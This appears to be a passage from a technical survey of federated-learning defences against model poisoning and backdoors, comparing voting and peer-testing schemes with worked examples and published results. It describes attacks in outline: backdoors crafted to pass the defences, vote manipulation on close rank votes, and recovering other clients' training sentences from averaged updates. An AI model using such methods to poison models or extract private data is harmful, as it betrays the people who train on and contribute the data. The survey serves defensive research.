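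Zhao and colleagues did not simulate lying testers. They calculated that with 10 malicious clients among 100, the chance of a poisoned group going to three malicious testers is about 0.0003. This figure covers only false votes that protect a poisoned group. But a single false vote can also halve the weight of a clean group, and in the running example about half of groups would have at least one malicious tester.

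The scheme also depends on the attack lowering accuracy on clean data. Rieger and colleagues tested it against an attack that didn't, and the backdoor worked on 100% of its inputs, compared with 80% in a model with no defence.

### DTrust: acting on a single alarm

A vote can suppress a correct warning if only one or two clients have the data needed to notice an attack. DTrust acts on one client's alarm instead. Ongun, Boboila and colleagues (2022), in *CELEST*, built it for a group of organisations that jointly train a detector of malicious web traffic. Each organisation keeps a small "trust dataset" of well-checked examples and tests every new averaged model on it. With $L$ for the loss of the new model and $L_{\min}$ for the lowest loss so far, it raises an alarm if

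$$\frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\min}}$$

exceeds a threshold. It then sends its trust dataset to the server, together with the number of the round that produced the best model. The server checks the examples with public tools such as VirusTotal, a service that scans files and web addresses for malware. It also confirms that the earlier model did better on them.

Next, the server looks for the client responsible by averaging the updates again, leaving out one client at a time. Suppose the loss has risen from 0.20 to 0.50. Leaving out client 7 would reduce it to 0.25, while leaving out any other single client would reduce it only to about 0.49. The server removes client 7 and continues from the average without its update. DTrust tests only averaged models, but it can still exclude a single client if the server keeps the individual updates. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot see those updates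 and can only return to an earlier model.

Ongun and colleagues split the traffic of two university networks among 30 simulated clients. Five attackers labelled one kind of malicious traffic as harmless and scaled up their updates. Five of the honest clients held correctly labelled examples of that traffic. The researchers scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

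| Traffic that the attackers tried to hide | Score without an attack | Score without a defence | Score with DTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen data leaving the network | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Attack on home routers | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Exploit of a web framework | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

In the first scenario, norm clipping alone also ended at 0.11, and adding it to DTrust made little difference. This is one of the few direct comparisons between client testing and a norm limit, and it clearly favours testing, although attackers made up a sixth of the clients. DTrust detected the poisoning in fewer than four rounds in all three scenarios. That is reassuring because leaving out one client at a time could fail against a group. If five attackers push in the same direction, removing one leaves four, so none of the five may stand out.

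No malicious client raised a false alarm in the tests. The server's check of the trust dataset gives some protection against false alarms, though it depends on an outside source of correct labels. Such sources exist for malware, but hospitals in a consortium have no public service that can confirm the diagnosis on a scan, and they might not be allowed to send the scan to the server.

### CrowdGuard: looking inside the network

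Rieger and colleagues designed CrowdGuard for backdoors that leave ordinary predictions unchanged. They reason that a backdoored model must still process its inputs differently somewhere to react to the trigger. Their voters therefore compare the outputs of all its layers, including the hidden ones between input and prediction.

Every client tests every update. For each of its own examples, a voter measures how far each layer's output moves when it replaces the current shared model with another client's locally trained one. It divides this by the movement that its own trained model causes, which it knows to be honest. With $d_m$ for the movement caused by client $m$'s model and $d_j$ for that caused by the voter's own, the score is

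$$h = \operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{d_m}{d_j} - 1\right)\left(\frac{d_m}{d_j} - 1\right)^2$$

If the voter's own model moves a layer by 0.20 and another model moves it by 0.22, the other model's score is 0.01. A third model that moves it by 0.50 scores 2.25. Squaring the relative difference makes large differences stand out. The voter does this once with straight-line distances and once with angles, and averages the scores separately for each class.

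The voter then reduces the scores to one number per model using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the models differ most. If all the models are honest, the numbers above and below the median should be spread in roughly the same way. The voter runs statistical tests for differences between the two groups in mean, variance and overall shape, and also looks for outliers. If it finds a difference or an outlier, it splits the models into two clusters, removes the smaller one and tests again. Repeating this lets it find several different backdoors in one round. The voter's ballot lists every model as clean or suspicious.

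The server first sorts the ballots into two clusters by similarity and discards the smaller one, which removes blatant false votes. It then adopts the most common ballot among those that remain. By comparison, in a simple majority vote with 11 honest and 9 malicious clients, if the malicious clients approve everything and one honest client mistakenly approves a poisoned model, the vote on that model is tied 10 to 10 and it is accepted.

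Rieger and colleagues tried this and several other patterns of false votes, which none of the other three studies did. With one honest mistake, majority voting caught 88.9% of the poisoned models, and with two it caught 77.8%. The two-step method caught all of them in every case.

The method needs many honest voters to submit exactly the same ballot. Suppose all 100 clients in the standing example vote on 100 updates, and each honest voter misjudges 2% of them at random. Only about 11 of the 80 honest ballots (13%) would then have no errors. The 20 malicious clients could all submit the same ballot, correct except that it approves one poisoned update. That ballot would be similar enough to the honest ones to survive the first step, and it would probably be the most common one in the second.

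In the published tests, honest voters rarely made mistakes. Most of these tests used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, nine of them malicious. CrowdGuard caught every poisoned update and kept every honest one across different backdoors, degrees of uneven data and attackers that knew the defence. It also did so with 100 clients, 49 of them malicious. The one exception was the first round of training from random parameters, when it accepted every update, though the backdoor did not take hold. The perfect scores all come from tests by CrowdGuard's designers, and they do not show where the method starts to fail.

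### What peer testing costs

The table shows the four schemes applied to the running example, which has 100 updates per round, ten voters and a 45 MB model. The model is about the size of ResNet-18, a common image classifier with some 11 million parameters.

| Scheme | What clients test | What the server can do | Extra download per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaFFLe | Averaged model | Discard the round | About 1 GB (22 models) |
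| Zhao and colleagues | Groups of five | Reduce a group's weight or drop it | 270 MB (6 groups) |
| DTrust | Averaged model | Exclude a client | None, if clients receive the model anyway |
| CrowdGuard | Each update | Exclude a client | 4.5 GB (100 updates) |

BaFFLe's figure is for a voter that has kept nothing from earlier rounds. A client that votes in one round out of ten and stores the models it receives would need about half as much data. Andreina and colleagues used smaller models of about 10 MB and estimated that each voter would have to receive about 200 MB. They expected compression to cut this to 20 MB. They also suggested using the same clients as voters and trainers, so that a client tests the last averaged model before training and sends its vote with its next update.

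On a connection of 100 megabits per second, 1 GB takes about 80 seconds to transfer and 4.5 GB takes six minutes. Hospitals and banks could manage either, but even 1 GB in every round is a lot for a phone.

Testing takes less computation than training because the voter runs the model without adjusting it. CrowdGuard's voters needed 29.5 seconds on average to check 20 small models inside protected hardware, or 12.8 seconds with a graphics processor outside it. If the time grows in proportion to the number of models, checking 100 inside the protected hardware would take about two and a half minutes. Memory may be a tighter limit. The layer outputs come to 94,218 numbers per image, so a client that holds the outputs for all 2,560 of its images at once would need nearly 1 GB.

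### What voters can learn about their peers

An update can reveal more than which words a user typed. *TIGER* (2026) describes a large body of work on gradient inversion, which reconstructs training examples from an update. Much of this work assumes that the attacker is the server, but peer testing also lets other clients attempt the attack.

A client may not need to see individual updates to recover other clients' data. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues showed in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (November 2026) that a participant who follows the training rules and uses only what the server sends to everyone can recover other clients' sentences word for word from the averaged model.

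The attacker first subtracts the new model from the old one to get the round's average update, then removes its own contribution. In many language models, the remainder shows which words the other clients trained on. The attacker assembles likely sentences from these words and computes the update each would have caused. If the remainder contains that update, the sentence was in someone's data. The attacker then subtracts the update, which makes the other sentences easier to find, and repeats the search.

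In one test, four clients trained a small language model on 32 short film-review sentences each. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly and produced no false ones. It found 51 in its first pass and the rest after subtracting those. With 512 sentences in the average, it recovered about 40%, and with much more text the rate approached zero. The attack is fully effective on only one family of model designs. On GPT-2, which has a different design, a reduced version recovered 38 sentences over twelve settings.

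Text is easier to recover when the average contains less of it, so a voter that receives one client's update can probably recover text much more easily than one that sees only the full average. A group of five falls in between. BaFFLe avoids showing individual updates, but its model history creates another risk, because a voter can compare consecutive models to work out the average update of each of the last 20 accepted rounds, including those in which it was not selected.

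With secure aggregation, voters can test only averages, as in BaFFLe. Secure aggregation can't stop the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, because that attack needs only the average.

**Adding random noise** to the shared update can stop it. In the test with 128 sentences, Shrikanth and colleagues found that recovery fell to zero at every noise level they tried, while clipping had no effect. They did not report how much the noise harmed the model. Zhao and colleagues added noise to the group models before sending them to the testers, and found that small amounts had little effect on the models' accuracy. Rieger and colleagues are more sceptical, because noise also changes the behaviour the voters are trying to measure. When they tried noise as a defence against a backdoor, the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 50.6% and the backdoor still worked on 80% of its inputs.

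**Trusted hardware** lets voters test exact updates without seeing them. CrowdGuard runs the tests on each client's machine in an enclave, a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read. Before sending anything, the server checks remotely that the enclave is running the agreed program. The server also does its work in an enclave, which the clients check. A malicious client can still distort its vote by feeding its enclave false test data.

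Every voter also needs suitable hardware, and Rieger and colleagues leave out attacks that extract secrets from enclaves. If only some clients have the hardware, the server can restrict voting to them, but then a malicious minority of all clients could be a majority of the voters. The averaged model leaves the enclave at the end of each round, so a consortium that trains on private text would still have to protect the average, for example by adding noise.

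## Counting votes computed from the updates themselves

In the running example, a client that tests all 100 updates downloads 4.5 GB per round and can learn something about the other clients' data from what it receives. The server can avoid both problems by computing the votes itself. It measures the distances between updates and counts a vote from each update for the ones nearest to it. Clients don't test updates or submit votes, so an attacker can influence the vote only through the updates it sends. However, the server has to see every update, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

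These schemes assume that most clients are honest and that honest updates lie closer to each other than to malicious ones. Uneven data across clients can break the second assumption, even when only five clients vote.

### An election among five updates

Suppose five clients send updates for a model with a single parameter, and each update votes for its two nearest neighbours. Three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two attackers send 5.0 and 5.1. The honest updates all vote for each other. Each attacker's update votes for the other attacker's and must give its second vote to 1.1, the nearest honest update. The attackers' updates get one vote each, 0.9 and 1.0 get two each, and 1.1 gets four.

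Now suppose that the honest clients have uneven data and send 0, 2 and 4, and the attackers send 2.9 and 3.1.

| Update | Sender | Votes for | Votes received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Honest | 2 and 2.9 | 0 |
| 2 | Honest | 2.9 and 3.1 | 2 |
| 4 | Honest | 3.1 and 2.9 | 1 |
| 2.9 | Malicious | 3.1 and 2 | 4 |
| 3.1 | Malicious | 2.9 and 4 | 3 |

The attackers get the most votes although they are a minority. Five of their seven votes come from honest updates, which have no closer neighbours to vote for.

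Unlike a distance threshold, vote counting depends only on the order of the distances. If the attackers in the first example send 500 and 501, the vote counts stay the same, but the average distance from the honest update 1.0 to the others rises from about 2 to about 250. A threshold that suited an ordinary round would then reject everyone.

Second, each update has a fixed number of votes, which limits how much attackers can help each other. Suppose four honest clients send 0, 1, 2 and 3, and three attackers all send 6.5. Because the attackers' updates are identical, their average distance to all other updates is only 3.3, which is lower than the average for two of the honest updates (4.3 for 0 and 3.4 for 1). If each update votes for its three nearest neighbours instead, each attacker gets only two votes, both from the other attackers, and every honest update gets at least three.

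The same limit applies in the running example. If each of the 100 updates votes for 50 others, and the 20 malicious updates are identical and far from the rest, each malicious update gets 19 votes and the average honest update gets about 58. To win, the attackers need votes from honest updates, so they have to place their own updates among the honest ones, which counting votes doesn't prevent. In the table above, the malicious updates also have the lowest average distances, so a rule based on distance would have favoured them too.

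### FLARE: comparing what the models compute

An attacker can plant a backdoor while keeping its parameters close to those of honest clients. *FLARE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares the models' internal outputs, as CrowdGuard does, but does so on the server. The server holds a small set of clean examples, ten by default, which one or more trusted clients could supply. It runs every client's model on these examples and records the output of the second-to-last layer, a list of 128 numbers per example, which the paper calls a representation.

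Each model now has a set of ten representations. To compare the sets $R_i$ and $R_j$ of two models, the server computes their maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of whether two samples come from the same distribution:

$$\mathrm{MMD}_{ij} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\left[\sum_{\substack{a,b \in R_i\\ a \ne b}} k(a,b) + \sum_{\substack{a,b \in R_j\\ a \ne b}} k(a,b) - 2\sum_{a \in R_i}\sum_{b \in R_j} k(a,b)\right]$$

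Here $m$ is the number of examples, and $k(a,b)$ is close to 1 when the representations $a$ and $b$ are near each other and close to 0 when they are far apart. The result is small when the two sets overlap, because the last term cancels the first two, and large when the sets lie far apart, because the last term is close to 0.

Each model then votes for the half of the models nearest to it by this measure. The server turns the vote count $c_i$ of each client into a trust score, which is the weight of its update in the average:

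$$S_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{c_k/\tau}}$$

Wang and colleagues set $\tau = 1$, so each extra vote multiplies a client's weight by about 2.7. With the votes from the first five-client example, the attackers get 7% of the weight and the combined update is 1.36, which is much closer to the honest mean of 1.0 than the plain average of 2.62 is. With the votes in the table, the attackers get 87% of the weight and the combined update is 2.87, which is further from the honest mean of 2.0 than the plain average of 2.4 is.

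The formula also makes the weights very unequal when there are many clients. If 100 updates cast 50 votes each, an update with 60 votes has about 150 times the weight of one with 55. A few updates would then supply nearly the whole average, and most of the honest work would be wasted, as it is in Krum. A larger $\tau$ would fix this. At $\tau = 10$, the ratio is only 1.6.

### FLARE in tests

Most of the tests used ten clients, with the data divided evenly among them. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, and Kather (microscope images of bowel tissue). One client attacked in the backdoor tests and three in the tests of general damage. The table shows one attack of each kind. A good defence keeps backdoor success low and accuracy high.

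| Test | Plain average | Krum | FLTrust | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success, Fashion-MNIST | 58.3% | 98.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | 56.7% | 96.7% | 20.3% | 0% |
| Backdoor success, Kather | 91.7% | 51.6% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Accuracy under attack, Fashion-MNIST | 87.1% | 87.9% | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 | 58.8% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy under attack, Kather | 18.0% | 70.8% | 10.9% | 77.5% |

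FLARE cost little when nobody attacked. Its largest loss was on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 69.6% for plain averaging.

The success rates of zero are impressive but come from few attempts. Most of the published rates are multiples of one sixtieth, so each is probably based on about 60 attempts, and a true success rate of up to about 5% could still produce a zero.

FLTrust's collapse on the tissue images should also be interpreted with caution. Wang and colleagues suggest that angles between updates mean little when a model has very many parameters, but that wouldn't explain why FLTrust did well on the other two datasets. FLARE's ten examples all came from one class. If FLTrust had to train its reference update on the same ten examples, the lack of other classes could have caused the collapse, since Cao and colleagues had already shown that FLTrust fails when the server's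 data is unrepresentative.

With 20 clients, the backdoor's success rate stayed near zero as long as fewer than 30% of the clients were malicious. Wang and colleagues describe detection above that share as challenging, although the method's limit is 50% in principle. When each client had data from only some of the classes, two backdoor attacks succeeded on 1.6% and 5.0% of their inputs under FLARE, compared with 75% and 100% under Krum.

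FLARE was also tested against an attacker that knew the defence and trained its model to produce representations like those of honest models. FLARE gave this attacker an above-average trust score in two of the 20 rounds, but the backdoor didn't work in either. The attacker seems to have had to choose between passing the vote and planting the backdoor. This test had only one attacker, though, and several attackers with similar representations could also vote for each other.

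The server needed 3.2 seconds per round for ten clients and 28.3 seconds for 50. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, so 100 clients would take about a minute and a half. Clients don't have to download anything extra. In the journal version of *FLARE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues add a case study on YOLO, an object-detection system, and find that other layers deep inside the network also reveal poisoned models.

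### Snowball: a small election, then a larger one

FLARE gives every update some weight, whereas Snowball picks a few updates that are very likely to be honest and uses them to choose more. Qin, Chen and colleagues designed Snowball, in *Resisting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Bidirectional Elections and Individual Perspective*, for backdoors that change the parameters so slightly that there is no clear boundary between malicious and honest updates.

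The first election works one layer of the network at a time. For each update, the server sorts all the updates into clusters with k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre and then recalculates the centres. One centre starts at the voting update and the others at the updates furthest from it. The server then records a vote from that update for every update in its cluster. Within each layer, it weights the votes from 0 to 1, giving more weight to those from better-separated clusterings, and then adds up the weighted votes over all layers.

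FLARE fixes the number of votes each update casts, but here an update in a larger cluster casts more. It can still add at most 1 per layer to the support for any one update.

The server keeps only the 10% of updates with the most votes, which is five in a round of 50. Those five only need to come from the 40 or so honest updates, which is much easier to achieve than sorting all 50 correctly.

Five updates are too few for good training, so the server runs a second election to add more. It trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, with less error on inputs like those it was trained on. Qin and colleagues train it on the differences between the chosen updates, because five updates yield 20 training examples this way (counting both directions) and the differences between honest updates tend to be small and easy to learn. The server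 subtracts each remaining candidate from the chosen updates and adds the two candidates whose differences the network reconstructs best. It then retrains the network on the larger group and repeats the process until it has 25 updates.

If one of the first five updates is malicious, the network could learn to accept others like it. Qin and colleagues argue that a few such mistakes are tolerable because the network would still learn differences from honest updates more easily. They assume that honest updates become closer to each other than to malicious ones as training goes on, so the server starts the second election only after a number of rounds. Until then, it averages only the winners of the first.

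### What the votes add in Snowball

The tests used five datasets, with 20% of the clients malicious and the trigger in 30% of each malicious client's data. The server drew 50 of 200 clients per round on CIFAR-10 and 100 of 3,597 on FEMNIST. The table shows results for an attack with a small patch of pixels as the trigger. The bottom row gives results for a hypothetical filter that removes every malicious update and nothing else.

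| Rule | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor success, FEMNIST | Accuracy, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.0% | 75.9% | 99.7% | 82.8% |
| Krum | 97.7% | 74.5% | 100.0% | 82.1% |
| Votes for updates nearest the overall centre | 95.7% | 60.8% | 100.0% | 70.4% |
| First election only | 6.9% | 72.2% | 13.7% | 81.4% |
| Snowball | 3.0% | 74.3% | 1.2% | 82.2% |
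| Perfect filter | 2.7% | 75.1% | 0.2% | 83.0% |

The third and fourth rows are the most useful for judging votes. In the third, all updates vote for those nearest to a common centre, and the backdoor works almost every time. In the fourth, each update votes for its own neighbours, and the backdoor mostly fails. Both rules select the same number of updates, so the gain must come from how they vote. (The method of the first election also differs in other ways, such as working layer by layer, so the choice of neighbours may not account for all of it.)

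Krum's figures show that the second five-client example is realistic. On FEMNIST, Krum accepted 98% of the malicious updates and only 73% of the honest ones. The malicious updates were closer to their neighbours than many honest updates were, so Krum, which selects updates for their closeness, favoured them. Krum did much better on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, perhaps because their version kept a single update. Qin and colleagues' acceptance rates imply that they used Multi-Krum and averaged about 38 of the 50 updates on CIFAR-10.

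Snowball discards many honest updates because it keeps 25 of 50 however many are malicious. With ten attackers, it discards at least 15 of the 40 honest updates, or 37.5%. In most tests it discarded exactly that share and accepted no malicious updates. The effect on accuracy was small, about one and a half percentage points on CIFAR-10 compared with plain averaging. In the running example, the server would keep 50 updates and discard at least 30 of the 80 honest ones.

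On Sentiment140, a set of short messages that the model labels as positive or negative, the backdoor succeeded 14.5% of the time with Snowball and 9.9% with the perfect filter. The attackers in these comparisons trained on poisoned data but didn't shape their updates to win votes. Snowball could be much weaker against attackers that do.

### FedCmp: many small votes

FLARE and Snowball treat votes from neighbours as a sign of honesty. *FedCmp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses votes to find clients that behave too consistently. It argues that an attacker can compute values that look like honest ones but has trouble imitating how honest values vary from one parameter to the next.

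The server picks a number of parameters at random from a layer near the output, where honest values vary most. For each one, it does the following:

1. It lines up the values that all the clients sent for that parameter.
2. It sorts the values into several clusters with k-means and merges these into two groups.
3. It gives one vote to each client in the first group.

After going through all the sampled parameters, the server sorts the clients' vote totals into two clusters and keeps the clients in the larger one.

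Suppose the server samples 100 parameters in the running example. An honest client's value is sometimes high and sometimes low compared with the others, so the client falls into the first group about half the time and gets around 50 votes. The 20 attackers calculate their values by the same formula, which puts them in the same relative position nearly every time. If that position is in the first group for 90 of the 100 parameters, each attacker gets 90 votes. The totals form two clusters, with 80 clients near 50 and 20 clients at 90, and the server removes the 20 clients with the higher totals.

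Counting votes this way can catch updates that are close to honest ones on every parameter, which a distance rule would miss. It also needs no test data, and the server only has to cluster a sample of the parameters. But the reasoning assumes that attackers calculate their updates instead of training them. A client that trains normally on mislabelled pictures sends values that vary much like honest ones, so its vote total may well fall in the middle with theirs.

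In the last step, k-means splits any set of differing totals into two clusters. The server would therefore remove some honest clients even in a round without attackers, unless it also checked whether the clusters were far enough apart.

Wang and colleagues tested FedCmp on three datasets against five attacks that alter updates directly, and report that it outperformed four other defences. Their overview of nine schemes gives FedCmp an accuracy of 97.6%, Krum 94.0%, and the other seven between 96.6% and 97.8%. These figures don't distinguish FedCmp from simpler rules. Its main advantage would have to appear under carefully designed attacks. Testing it against attackers that train on poisoned data would be a good check of its underlying assumption.

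### Voting on single parameters: Federated Rank Learning

The server can also hold a separate vote on each parameter. If a client can send only a rank or a sign, it can't scale up its update, so the server doesn't need a norm limit.

Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *FRL*, use rankings as votes. Their method, Federated Rank Learning, starts from a neural network with random parameters that never change, and training consists of choosing which connections to keep. This can work because large random networks contain smaller ones that perform about as well as a trained network. Each client uses its own data to rank the connections in each layer from least to most useful, and sends the ranking to the server.

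The server adds up the positions. In an example with six connections, numbered 0 to 5, one client ranks them in the order 4, 0, 2, 3, 5, 1. Connection 4 gets 0 points from this client, connection 0 gets 1 point, and so on up to 5 points for connection 1. Over three clients the totals are:

| Connection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 2 | 12 | 3 | 11 | 8 | 9 |

If the model keeps half the connections, it keeps 1, 3 and 5. This vote is a sum of ranks, which voting theorists call a Borda count, although Mozaffari and colleagues call it a majority vote. A connection can therefore win without being any client's first choice.

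A malicious client can send any ranking it likes, but it can't send anything else. With six connections, there are 720 possible rankings, and none gives a connection more than 5 points. Rankings also take less space than parameters. On CIFAR-10, each client exchanged 26.2 MB per round, compared with 40.2 MB for plain averaging.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with uneven data and 1,000 clients, of whom 25 trained in each round. The table shows accuracy under the strongest attack they tried that was meant to lower general accuracy.

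| Rule | No attackers | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 85.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 84.7% | 58.8% | 25.6% |
| Majority vote on the sign of each change (SignSGD) | 79.1% | 39.7% | 10.0% |
| Federated Rank Learning | 85.3% | 79.0% | 69.5% |

The method clearly outperforms the others here. The third row also shows that bounded votes aren't enough by themselves. In SignSGD, clients vote only on whether each parameter should go up or down, yet with 20% malicious clients the model was still no better than guessing.

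### Close votes

Mozaffari and colleagues also derive a bound on how often a vote goes wrong. They simplify the method so that each client votes yes or no on a connection and the server keeps it if more than half vote yes. With $n$ clients, a share $\alpha$ of them malicious, and a probability $p$ that an honest client votes to keep a useful connection, the chance of losing that connection is at most

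$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n\,p(1-p)}{\bigl(n\,(p + \alpha(1-2p) - \tfrac{1}{2})\bigr)^2}}$$

With 25 clients, 20% of them malicious, the bound is 12.5% when $p = 0.9$ but 82% when $p = 0.6$, which guarantees little. The bound is therefore useful only for connections that honest clients largely agree on.

They argue that the bound also covers the real method, because ranks carry more detail than yes-or-no votes. This isn't obvious, because a malicious client can move a connection from the top of its ranking to the bottom, which may change the total by much more than honest clients' small disagreements do.

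In the table of six connections, connection 5 enters the model with 9 points and connection 4 is left out with 8, so a small change in one client's ranking could swap them.

*Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can replace a large part of the model by concentrating on these close votes, where a connection's total lies near the cut-off. They don't need to see the honest clients' rankings to do it. Most connections (the "edges" of the title) in a layer have totals too far from the cut-off for a minority of clients to move them across it, so an attack spread over the whole ranking wastes most of its influence.

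Mozaffari and colleagues treated a complete reversal of the ranking as the worst case. In tests by Gong and colleagues with 20% malicious clients, reversal lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to 73.0%, while the new attack lowered it to 24.2%. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 98.0% under reversal and 43.6% under the new attack. An older attack based on random noise also did more damage than reversal on CIFAR-10, lowering accuracy to 45.0%, so the original tests seem to have used too weak an attack.

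Across four datasets and eight versions of the defence, the new attack reduced the model's accuracy by an average of 53%. With a smaller share of malicious clients (10%), accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell to about 30%. Increasing the total number of clients made almost no difference.

Those figures come from evenly distributed data. When Gong and colleagues made the data uneven, the damage grew because honest clients agreed less about which connections to keep and more votes were close.

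Adding other defences to the ranking method helped little. Gong and colleagues tried seven, including Multi-Krum and FLTrust, and the attack still removed between 40% and 72% of the accuracy. They also designed a check specifically for this attack. It excludes clients whose chosen connections overlap least with everyone else's. On CIFAR-10, the check reduced the accuracy loss only from 72% to 65%, and it lowered accuracy by ten percentage points when nobody attacked. Honest clients also disagree about the connections near the cut-off, so disagreement there doesn't identify an attacker.

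Limiting each client to one vote therefore doesn't limit the damage to the model, because a minority decides every vote on which the honest majority is nearly evenly split, and a neural network involves a very large number of votes. The published version of the method is *Every Vote Counts* (USENIX Security, 2023).

### FedVote: scoring clients by agreement

FedVote also holds a vote on each parameter, but it then uses the results to judge the clients that voted. In *Federated Learning via Plurality Vote*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2021) train a network in which nearly every parameter is either +1 or −1. Each client trains with values between −1 and +1, then randomly rounds each value to one or the other before sending it. The closer a value is to +1, the more likely it is to become +1. A parameter at 0.6, for example, has an 80% chance of becoming +1 and a 20% chance of becoming −1.

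The server takes the majority vote for each parameter. It also sends back the share of clients that voted +1, and the next round of training starts from that share, so the size of the majority affects training. On average, using the share gives the same result as averaging the clients' values before rounding. The random rounding therefore adds no protection beyond the fixed range, and plain FedVote lost accuracy rapidly as the number of attackers grew.

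The version meant to resist attacks adds a credibility score. With $d$ parameters, the score of client $m$ in one round is the share of its votes that match the majority:

$$\mathrm{CR}_m = \frac{\text{number of parameters on which client } m \text{ agrees with the majority}}{d}$$

The server averages this score with the client's earlier scores and weights the client's votes in proportion to the result.

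In the running example, suppose honest clients each vote with the honest majority on 80% of the parameters, and the 20 attackers train normally but reverse every sign. On a typical parameter, 64 honest clients and 4 attackers vote one way, and 16 honest clients and 16 attackers vote the other way. The honest side wins 68 to 32. Honest clients then score 0.8 and attackers 0.2, and the attackers' share of the total weight falls from 20% to about 6%.

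Yue and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with uneven data and 31 clients, up to 15 of them malicious. The attackers reversed the signs of their parameters, trained on wrong labels or sent random values. Accuracy fell by less than 7% in each case, a strong result with nearly half the clients malicious. The difference from plain FedVote suggests that the score accounts for most of this robustness.

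All three attacks aim at general damage, and two of them involve disagreeing with the majority on a large share of the parameters. A backdoor may require changing only a few parameters. An attacker that votes with the majority on 99% of the parameters scores 0.99, higher than the honest clients in the example above, and an honest client with unusual data could score even lower than those clients.

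Close votes are a problem for FedVote as well. Yue and colleagues prove that with $M$ clients and an average error probability of $s$ on some parameter, the majority is wrong with a probability of at most

$$\bigl(2s\,e^{1-2s}\bigr)^{M/2}$$

For 100 clients, this is about 0.4% if $s$ is 0.3 but 76% if $s$ is 0.45. The proof also assumes that clients make errors independently, which colluding attackers don't.

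Federated Rank Learning and FedVote both require a special kind of network, so a consortium that already trains an ordinary model can't adopt either just by changing how the server combines updates. *FedSECA*, by Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, instead uses the signs of ordinary updates as votes. The server first gives each client a weight based on how many others it agrees with on more than half of the signs. It then holds a weighted vote on whether each parameter should go up or down. Finally, it averages the clients' updates to each parameter, leaving out those with the losing sign.

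This last step makes the size of the updates matter again. If the vote on a parameter goes to "up" and the honest clients on that side send values around +0.1, an attacker that sends +50 is on the winning side and dominates the average. Benjamin and colleagues therefore also clip the updates to a norm limit. They compared their scheme, FedSECA, with ten other rules under seven attacks on three datasets, and report that each of the existing rules failed against at least some of the attacks, while FedSECA was more robust. Like the other schemes that count votes between updates, it requires most of the clients in the round to be honest.

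## Choosing the panel and the number of votes required

An honest majority of clients does not guarantee a correct vote on a model, because honest voters sometimes misjudge it and the server usually selects only a few voters per round, who may include an unusually large share of attackers. The server's operator therefore has to choose how many voters to put on the panel and how many votes to require for a rejection, which is called the quorum in this kind of vote.

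### Deriving the quorum

Suppose a panel has $n$ voters, $m$ of them malicious, and a share $e$ of the honest voters judge the model wrongly. If the model is clean, all the malicious voters can vote to reject it, and $e(n-m)$ honest voters join them by mistake. The quorum $q$ has to be higher than that total. If the model is poisoned, only the $(1-e)(n-m)$ honest voters who judge it correctly vote to reject it, and they have to be able to reach the quorum. Together, this gives

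$$m + e(n-m) < q \le (1-e)(n-m)$$

A suitable quorum can exist only if the left side is smaller than the right, which means

$$m < \frac{n(1-2e)}{2(1-e)}$$

For a panel of ten, the results are:

| Honest error rate | Most malicious voters tolerated | Quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 or 6 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 5 |

At an error rate of 0.5, honest voters do no better than a coin toss and the panel can't tolerate any malicious voters.

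Andreina and colleagues give a similar condition for BaFFLe, but they use the same symbol in different places for the share of honest voters who are right and the share who are wrong. They estimate that a panel of ten voters can tolerate fewer than 3.75 malicious ones when 40% of the honest voters miss an attack. This estimate assumes it is enough for the correct honest voters to outnumber the malicious ones, and it ignores honest voters who reject clean models. If honest voters also rejected clean models 40% of the time, the panel could tolerate only one malicious voter.

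The two error rates can be very different. Suppose honest voters wrongly reject 5% of clean models but miss half of the well-disguised attacks. If two of ten voters are malicious, a clean model gets 2.4 rejections on average from mistakes and false votes, while a poisoned one gets 4. The quorum should then be 3 or 4, and a quorum of 5 would usually let the attack through. Andreina and colleagues judged quorums from 5 to 7 safe on CIFAR-10, but none of their voters lied. If honest voters err 10% of the time, a quorum of 7 fails once three malicious voters approve a poisoned model, because the seven honest voters cast only 6.3 rejections on average.

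Andreina and colleagues suggest that the server could accept a model unless enough voters reject it, so that voters who don't respond can't hold up training. A voter who goes offline then has the same effect as one who votes to accept. If three voters are malicious, two honest ones are offline and the other five have an error rate of 0.1, a poisoned model gets 4.5 rejections on average, which is below a quorum of 5.

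### Unlucky panels

The number of malicious voters varies from panel to panel. If the server draws $n$ voters at random from $N$ clients, $M$ of them malicious, the chance of drawing exactly $k$ malicious voters is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{M}{k}\binom{N-M}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The numerator is the number of panels with $k$ malicious and $n-k$ honest voters, and the denominator is the number of all possible panels. When $N$ is very large, the draws are almost independent, so the binomial formula gives nearly the same answer.

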